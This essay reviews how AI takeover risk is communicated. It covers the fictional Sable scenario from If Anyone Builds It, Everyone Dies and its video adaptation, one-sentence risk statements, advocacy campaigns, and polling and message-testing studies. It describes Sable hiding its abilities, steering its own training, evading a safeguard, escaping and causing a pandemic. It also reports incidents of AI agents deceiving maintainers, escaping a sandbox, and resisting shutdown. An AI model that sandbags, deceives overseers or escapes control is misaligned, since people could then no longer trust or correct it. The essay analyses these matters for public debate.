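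Another writer on LessWrong proposed comparing AI to a wildfire. The AI would exploit every security flaw, mispriced market and corruptible official at the same time, just as a fire burns whatever is hot enough. The writer thought the example of a silent nanotechnology attack does show why people can't wait for a hostile AI to reveal itself before fighting it. But the example also makes the AI sound like an evil scientist, which may lead readers to look for human malice.

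Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they decided to tell a story because some people find the danger much more real when they imagine a particular path to ruin. They insist that "the arguments in Part I are what ultimately carry the case", and they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align with human goals or unrealistically weak.

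Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that Part I can make the book's case. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that the book offers vague theoretical arguments illustrated by parables, and that one of its three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI, Sable. If they are right about the arguments, the book relies more on Sable's story to persuade readers than its writers intended.

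### The story of Sable

In the story, a company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI with a human-like long-term memory that thinks as a single mind across 200,000 chips. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic has it work on a large collection of mathematical problems for sixteen hours, in which it has more thoughts than a person could have in fourteen thousand years. During the run, its thinking turns into something like a new language, and a safeguard that had worked on earlier models does not trigger.

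In a passage that AI in Context quotes from the book, Sable hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, because a proof would attract too much attention. It solves a few other problems instead, in a way that makes the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep.

After its escape, Sable breaks into Galvanic and swaps a smaller model the company is building for one that suits Sable's purposes. It also builds an obedient version of itself that specializes in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves. By the story's final chapter, Sable is a superintelligence with molecular machines. It boils the oceans to cool its equipment and takes apart stars for fuel.

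### Why they told it this way

Yudkowsky and Soares answer eight questions about these choices on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They picked an opening that was easy to write, but they list other ways the story could have begun. Someone might discover a better way for AI to learn over its lifetime. Progress might stall for years until researchers find a new algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI systems might take on more and more of the economy while people patch each problem as it appears, until one ordinary day the systems are able to push humanity aside if they act together. This last version resembles the gradual scenarios that Clarke and Martin describe, so Yudkowsky and Soares consider a slow route possible, although they wrote about a different one.

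They also made Galvanic more careful than they expect the most reckless real companies to be. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that readers might otherwise think the AI won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. Like Karnofsky, who limits his AI to human abilities, they give the sceptic a favourable assumption and try to win the argument anyway.

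Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares slowed the middle of the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make it easier to follow. On the book's website, they say they aimed for "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". They point out that real technology sometimes arrives much more suddenly, as when the world learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima.

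Yudkowsky and Soares chose the ending of their takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* differently from the rest, basing it on their best guess at the limits of what physics allows. The book's website lists the speculative technologies involved, including artificial ribosomes and computers the size of stars. They add there that it doesn't matter exactly how close a superintelligence could get to those limits, because the ending is partly meant to give a sense of the stakes.

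A reader therefore follows a fairly familiar plot for two chapters before the strangest technology appears. Bensinger had objected to winning people over with ordinary material before introducing the weird parts, and the story follows much the same order. But the book contains both, so anyone who finishes it will see what the authors believe.

### "More plausible, and thus less realistic"

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their story as "plausible" but not "realistic". By "plausible" they mean believable to a reader today, and by "realistic" they mean similar to the way events will actually happen. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would confuse a reader and strain belief. They ask readers to imagine explaining social media and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator and would need a new picture of the world before any of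 it made sense.

In their more recent example, Elon Musk's company xAI released a pornographic anime companion and won a US defence contract while the most advanced version of its chatbot, Grok, was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. The authors think readers would have rejected this in a novel. By leaving such things out, they made Sable's world tidier than the one they expect.

Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely to happen exactly as written, even if nothing in it is strange. Suppose a story has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance of going as written if the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole story happens is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Each step can seem reasonable to the reader even though the complete path is unlikely. The authors accept this, and base their confidence in the outcome on the claim that many other paths lead to it.

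### The video's second round of choices

AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' video channel, then adapted the story, simplifying it and bringing it closer to current AI. The video's makers thought the abilities the book gives Sable could plausibly exist within a few years, but the most powerful models of the time lacked several of them.

| Feature of Sable | In the book | In the video |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mostly lists of numbers | Words and parts of words |
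| Structure | One mind across 200,000 chips | Many separate copies |
| Changing itself | Answers problems so as to influence its next training | Retrains itself directly |

The makers list eight key changes from the book, which they made to simplify the story or to make Sable more like current systems. They give both reasons for five of the changes. They dropped Sable's long-term memory and its use of other Sable versions only for simplicity, and changed how much it thinks only to match current systems more closely. They wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without any major breakthrough in design, and they say they aren't criticizing the book's realism.

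In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares picked one comprehensible path out of the many they consider possible. The video makers then picked the parts of that path that were easiest to explain and closest to existing products. Both choices made the story more familiar, so someone who only watches the video sees a less strange future than the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Some of the changes also affect what a viewer might want done about the danger. In the book, Sable's private way of thinking helps it get past a safeguard, which is a reason to worry about AI that reasons in a form people can't read. The video's Sable reasons in words, which staff could at least try to monitor. A viewer might reasonably ask why nobody read them, and might trust monitoring more than a reader of the book would.

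### Whether openness corrects the skew

In these explanations, the authors admit that they slowed the story down, removed the oddities and gave Sable a cautious opponent, so a careful reader can allow for something faster, stranger and worse managed. 80,000 Hours collects the video's references in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, including the list of changes, several critiques of the book and a section on how realistic the Sable story is. That section links to research on individual behaviours, such as AI models resisting shutdown or noticing that someone is testing them. Such research can make single steps more credible, but it doesn't show how likely the steps are to occur together.

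To find these explanations, though, a viewer must leave the video for a page of references and then open a separate document, and presumably most don't. Yudkowsky dealt with this better in *AGI Ruin*, where he needed an example of an act drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He chose burning all the world's graphics chips. In the same paragraph, he said that he doesn't advocate this and that he picked it because every real option he knew of was outside what people consider acceptable to discuss. But he didn't name those options or say which one he would actually choose.

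The explanations also give reasons but no probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares list three other openings without saying how likely each is compared with theirs. Someone who suspects that published stories contain too many sudden takeovers would need to know how often the authors expect a gradual one. Yudkowsky and Soares may have no figure to give, since they say that nobody can foresee the path. Even if they were completely candid, they couldn't correct a skew that arises because many writers independently prefer the same kind of plot. More stories could help if someone chose them to cover the whole range of possibilities, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they would have liked to tell ten, or a hundred, because that would be "even more convincing".

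## Saying little about how a takeover would happen

A writer can also warn about AI without describing how a disaster would happen. People who agree that AI could end in disaster often disagree about how, so a warning that picks one mechanism may lose those who expect another. All of them can sign a warning that picks none. Such a warning may also sound more measured, because it still conveys danger but leaves out details that sceptics might ridicule, such as molecular machines.

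### Twenty-two words

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which Rethink Priorities later tested on the American public. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology as signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

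The center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that some industry leaders had voiced their worries only in private. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. Hendrycks said that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message".

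In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an earlier letter from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Roose reports that few of them came from the leading AI companies, whereas three of those companies' chief executives signed the May sentence. But the March letter asked the companies to stop work, which alone may explain why so few of their people signed.

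The signatories of the May sentence did not say how AI would cause extinction, how likely this was, or what anyone should do about it. They also did not say that AI systems would act against human wishes, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign, and so could someone who expects machines to seize power. The list of names shows that many experts took extinction seriously, but not that they expected a takeover.

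That week, an AI professor complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that the signatories had given "no tangible scenario". The professor knew many of them and respected their work, but thought that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how it would happen. The center's website listed eight broad risks, and only the use of AI for weapons seemed to the professor capable of causing extinction. Even there, the main worry appeared to be chemical weapons, which are already illegal. When senators twice asked Altman for his worst case, he replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". The professor concluded that the public was generally alarmed but had nothing to do about it.

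### A demand without a mechanism

The next major statement gave people something to demand but still didn't describe how a takeover would happen. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on 22 October 2025. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

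A short note above the text lists people's concerns about superintelligence, from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity to national security risks and "even potential human extinction". The institute doesn't describe the events that would lead to any of these outcomes.

The signatories' comments show why it might have been hard to agree on a story about how a takeover would happen. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects several of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes about a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. A story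 in which machines release a pathogen would have expressed Russell's worry much better than Gordon-Levitt's. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

Leaving out the mechanism shifted the argument to the ban itself. The policy writer Dean Ball said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* recounts the replies. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent as a way to show that many people care before anyone works out a plan. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restricting child labour is far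 easier.

Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition about safety troubled him because he didn't see how research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed and assumed that the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent. If Ball was right about himself, though, the drafters' attempt to sound moderate led a moderate critic to speak out when he would otherwise have stayed neutral.

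Some campaigns present the same warning and demand directly to politicians. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page says that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to contain it, and that it could cause human extinction. The introductory text doesn't explain how extinction would happen. More than 125 British lawmakers support the campaign, but ControlAI has also briefed over 400 lawmakers in several countries and helped constituents send thousands of messages. The support might therefore suggest that politicians don't need a mechanism, though the short text can't be the only reason for it.

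### Official reports and a company essay

Official reports have a further reason to say little, since they are supposed to summarize evidence. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early that year, found that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might. If so, the report says little about how it would happen partly because the evidence is lacking, whatever effect this also has on its tone.

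Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* does mention abilities an AI would need for a takeover, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. An AI could use both in almost any of the scenarios described so far, from renting servers in secret to building molecular machines. A general description is therefore more practical for governments, which can test for these abilities without settling which scenario is right.

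The report also classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code, and discusses cyberattacks and manipulation mainly as things that people do with AI. Hacking and persuasion are also two of the most common takeover mechanisms, so an official who reads the chapters separately may learn about them without connecting them to loss of control.

Amodei made a similar division in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 19,000 words that he published in January 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* lists three of the dangers he described: AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Semafor names a weapon for the individuals but no means by which AI would seize power. A short summary leaves out much of a long essay, but many more people will read a paragraph of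 news than the full text.

Amodei explains his tone by saying that he wants people to discuss the risks "in a careful and well-considered manner", and he asks them to avoid "doomerism". He also warns against dismissing the danger. He thinks disaster is plausible because AI is unpredictable, but not inevitable. He names the outcome that others call science fiction, while trying to distance himself from people who sound certain it will happen.

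### When restraint becomes concealment

Mowshowitz finds this posture misleading. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he accuses Amodei of presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes when the evidence mostly supports one side. He also says that Amodei attacks anyone who "speaks too plainly" or says things that might seem too weird, which narrows the actions people will consider. On this view, a moderate writer can do harm even if every sentence is true, because readers learn to distrust blunter writers.

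Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI company Conjecture, had made a harsher accusation in 2023 against people who wanted AI development to stop but argued in public for milder measures, for fear of losing credibility. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, and they called it cowardice. Yudkowsky and Soares are also impatient with understatement, and they titled a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist".

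People who favour restraint can answer that they leave things out so that others will listen. Hendrycks did not want a long list of proposals to dilute his message. Charlotte Siegmann, who co-founded a think tank that studies AI risks, welcomed his statement while admitting that talk of how AI could end humanity "can feel like science fiction". According to The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*, she then immediately named causes she thought easier to accept, such as competition, carelessness and the unsolved problem of controlling AI systems.

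Whether a writer is concealing anything depends on what they believe. If Amodei thinks disaster is plausible but avoidable, he conceals nothing by saying so, and Mowshowitz's disagreement with him is really about the odds. Someone who privately expects extinction but publicly calls for "responsible innovation" is concealing their view. Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of writer they are reading, because both may publish the same words.

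The critics also accept short statements. Mowshowitz was happy to sign the one-sentence 2023 statement and thought it much better than the pause letter, which opponents have used for years to mock anyone who mentions the danger. Soares supported the 2025 statement, although he would have worded it differently. A person can leave out how a takeover would happen and still be frank about how bad and how likely the outcome is.

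### Putting the probability first

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said little about how a takeover would happen. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had led alignment research at OpenAI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. But by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

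Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto. He opened with what he called the most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He then defined a takeover by its result: AI systems would "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview the following week, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

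Christiano did go on to mention some means. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he described an AI recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, a person on the street might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) recounts a real incident he cited, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then created a false user to persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable.

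Christiano gave a fuller account in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), which spends about 15 of its 99 minutes on how a takeover could happen. Patel's introduction promises a concrete scenario. Christiano was therefore willing to describe one, but he gave the probability first and saved the scenario for an audience that had time for it, so nobody could accuse him of hiding what he thought.

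This order has a drawback, because the press had to shorten the warning without a mechanism to include. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, came from Christiano's remark that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. On its own, "AI accident" could mean a crash or a faulty medical device. Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", goes further than the remarks he quotes. Christiano had put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if development isn't slowed, and had called mass death reasonably likely if one occurred. The most likely single cause of death can also have a probability well below half.

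### The "Do Not Accept" campaign

In the same month, MIRI launched a campaign that gave much less explanation. The *Do not accept* website imitates the terms of service that people click through without reading, and lists what AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. Two of the terms are that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control and that nobody understands how they work. A later one reads "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone", and visitors can sign to say they don't.

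The first evidence MIRI gives under that term is the 2023 sentence about extinction, signed by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, among others. It can't support so strong a claim, because the signatories agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority and gave no probability. Hendrycks had kept the sentence short so that people with different views could sign it. Three years later, MIRI was using their signatures to support a view that some of them reject. Amodei, for example, says that disaster isn't inevitable.

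MIRI has published its reasoning, but someone who sees only an advertisement won't encounter it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which takes about 39 minutes to read, argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. Earlier that year, MIRI's communications manager explained in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that most of the institute's material would be basic, but that she also wanted technical readers, partly because they would hold MIRI to a high standard.

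One LessWrong user thought this would make the campaign's film ineffective. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complains that the film never defines superintelligence, which viewers may confuse with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, and gives them no reason to believe that superintelligence threatens everything they love. rcc doesn't object to emotional appeals, but says that advertisers normally show people something bad and ask them to help stop it, whereas this film shows them extinction and asks them to stop superintelligence. "No link is made between ASI [artificial superintelligence] and human extinction", rcc writes, so viewers only come away agreeing that extinction is bad, as they already did.

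Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone. He said the field has plenty of introductions for people who enjoy arguments, and that many others respond better when the emotion comes first. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, since its absence suggests that few people care. He also found the link intuitive because companies are building something smarter than people that doesn't always do what they want. rcc answered that most people judge AI by bad helpdesk chatbots and find the step from a chatbot to the Terminator absurd.

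None of them had data on the film's viewers. Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey gives rcc some support, since many of those who rejected the extinction statement doubted the link itself. But the survey was done three years and several public incidents earlier, and it didn't test the reactions of people who had seen an advertisement. If Biddulph is right, that is awkward for MIRI, because viewers who fill the gap from *The Terminator* will picture armed robots at war with humans who can fight back. In the ending that is Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess, humans would have no chance to fight back.

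## Starting from familiar harms and real incidents

A campaign can also begin with a familiar worry, such as job loss or children confiding in chatbots, and bring in AI takeover later or leave it to specialists. Steckler gave similar advice about dealing with officials. Campaigners who recommend this approach for the general public have also tried it on audiences, unlike most of the writers discussed so far.

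### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want laws that make it less likely. Most people favour strict rules for AI, but in polls they rank it well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When voters pay little attention to an issue, lobbyists and institutions largely decide it. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners must get more people to care about AI, and that warnings of extinction won't do this.

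Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. First, people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend the worldview they already have, so they play down or reject the message. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch attention and then meet this resistance. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which progress keeps accelerating, feels unrealistic. Third, people engage less with information they can't relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced "being disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines".

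Trippenbach and colleagues include an apparent counterexample, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, in their list of films that made the public care about an issue. They answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, people can face the idea of mass death when they have seen something like it. AI takeover has no such precedent, though an incident with a real AI system might provide a small one.

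Their other evidence is online search data. Between August 2021 and September 2025, few people searched for "AI extinction", although searches peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, then rose as the press covered Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a lawsuit. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search figures are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting engagement.

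Like Leicht in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, they don't want a popular movement devoted only to AI safety. They hope for something more like environmentalism, which merged worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security into one political cause. Anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to pre-release safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections, which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems. But the campaign could also stop at age limits and parental controls, which might calm the public without building any capacity to regulate powerful AI.

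Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological barriers apply to AI. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested the premise about personal relevance on two other subjects, attacks on satellites and cuts to science funding. They built a system that helps people write a story about their own life in a possible future, such as one in which hackers attack satellites and disrupt daily routines. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same subject, writing these stories made the risk feel closer by 0.38 standard deviations for satellites and 0.36 for science funding. Support for the related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites, but by only 0.16 for science funding.

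So a risk can feel closer without people's politics changing much. In the experiments, a personal story made a satellite attack feel close, even though few people have lived through one. This suggests that campaigners might be able to do the same with AI takeover instead of writing about jobs, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not try this.

### Eighteen messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four random messages and asked for the most and the least compelling, so each person saw a given message about three times. This method,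 called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

The message about jobs had the highest average score, followed by the one about children. The message about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. The abstract says it did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

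A single message could make a large difference to a theme's average. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did very badly. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The result for existential risk also rests on only three messages, and a better-written one might have done better.

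A more basic limit is that the method only ranks messages against one another, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it persuades people or gets them to act. The jobs result may be an example of this. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

A randomized trial supports part of this ranking. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, had told potential funders in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that there was virtually no research on mobilizing people around AI governance. In March 2026, the lab asked 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms and then report how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index,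 job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

Extinction therefore came last in both countries, which is the best evidence for this approach. The trial results are less consistent about what should replace it. Jobs led in the United States but trailed far behind environmental harms in Britain, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme. In another experiment, Brodeur of the University of Ottawa found that a negative message about AI's energy use increased support for regulation.

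The essay's other evidence is weaker. It compares the roughly 300 people who attended a London protest by the campaign group PauseAI with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a march. The founder also cites a finding by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, describe this concern as steady at around 60%, and cite the same foundation's survey among their sources. These conflicting readings of the polls make it hard to argue that warnings of extinction have backfired.

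### An incident in place of a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened to it. The script began with familiar harms involving jobs, data centres, children and privacy. It then moved on to future catastrophes, including AI acting alone against humans, and ended with proposed laws.

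In the July script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, were worried about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, the full extent of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident became public, and the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident.

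Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Engagious summarizes the incident as an OpenAI model escaping its "sandbox", hacking others and engaging in deception. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where developers can run software without affecting anything outside it. The summary doesn't include the model's goal, which matters for a warning about takeover because a model might break out of a sandbox just to finish a task someone gave it.

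Engagious says the new account had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real. The firm had expected talk of present-day harms to make the later warnings believable, but had not foreseen that people would also need an example of actual harm.

The focus groups can't show how much of this effect came from the incident, because Engagious made other changes between the rounds. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with a much more successful claim that AI is dehumanizing. The executives' names may also have put some conservatives off, in which case removing them would have helped whatever took their place. Engagious doesn't report dial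 scores or the number of participants. Focus groups are usually small, and participants hear one another's reactions, so they are a poor way to estimate how many people a message would persuade, though they are good for finding out which objections people raise.

Participants also considered six policies:

- The US Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
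- They would also need a "kill switch" to turn off an AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

In July, people supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. If the finding holds in larger samples, a campaign for these six measures wouldn't have to convince anyone that a takeover is possible. Worry could still matter, since a frightened supporter might push harder for a law or keep supporting it when it becomes costly.

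### Changing estimates of the danger

Other researchers have measured beliefs directly and found that they depend a lot on the setting. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate. As a control, one of the arguments was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

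In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve kept them the same. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, for an average increase of about 1.3%. Testing a message without opposition may therefore overstate how well it will work, because most campaigns will meet some. Engagious tested a pro-AI script, but participants found many of its claims about health, food and the economy hard to believe. A shrewder opponent would probably have attacked the account of the Hugging Face incident.

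The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because of the speed of change or dangerous new tools. Arguments about AI as a new species or a hostile agent raised them less. This somewhat supports starting from what people know, but only about 45 people read each argument, so chance could explain much of the order. The control argument, which was about music production and not a threat to humanity, was also the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and took this result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise.

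The argument from expert opinion did worst, which seems consistent with the failure of the executives' warnings among conservatives. But a reader of the results pointed out that participants may simply have moved towards the number in the argument, which gave 5% as an example of the chance of extinction that experts accept. Participants' own estimates were higher, averaging 24% with a median of 11%.

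A live event had a larger effect, even though it included counterarguments. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, then put common objections to him for about 35 minutes, and Soares also took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who took a survey before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered theirs and the rest kept the same answer.

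Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Soares could answer each objection as it came, whereas AI Impacts printed counterarguments without replies, which may be why objections weakened the case so much more there.

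However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, the speaker was one of the two researchers, and people may have felt pressure to give higher answers straight after the talk. Soares has not shown that the talk would work on people who would never have gone to it, and those are the people Trippenbach and colleagues want to reach.

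### Concern, policy support and action

A message that makes people more afraid may not be the best way to win their support for a law. Johanna, who presented results on the Effective Altruism Forum from an Oxford master's dissertation, divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one fearful, one hopeful and one mixed, and the fourth was a control group. Every article covered both people misusing AI and AI getting out of control.

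The fearful article raised people's sense of risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article had more faith that regulation would work and found the article more credible.

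These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people ignore reminders of death. Many readers accepted a frightening warning and afterwards thought the danger was greater. But the study used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also says the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Frightening readers may even make them less confident in a remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little immediate effect. To check that a text could change views in one sitting, they also had 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and became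 less confident in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. For safety testing, the answers were about 37 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not.

Safety testing is one of the policies Trippenbach and colleagues want, and Johanna found that people support regulation more when they think it will work. A campaigner who frightens people and then asks for tests may therefore need to explain why tests would help. Hou and colleagues did not compare these readers with a group that read nothing, though, and they asked different questions before and after the reading, both about testing and about humans losing control of AI. Readers became gloomier about AI, but the result on loss of control, the danger closest to takeover, was inconclusive.

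Wilson reports a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explainer about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People often judge changes in their own opinions poorly, and they may give the answers they think the article was meant to produce. Still, the result gives no sign that a short text about superintelligence puts most readers off.

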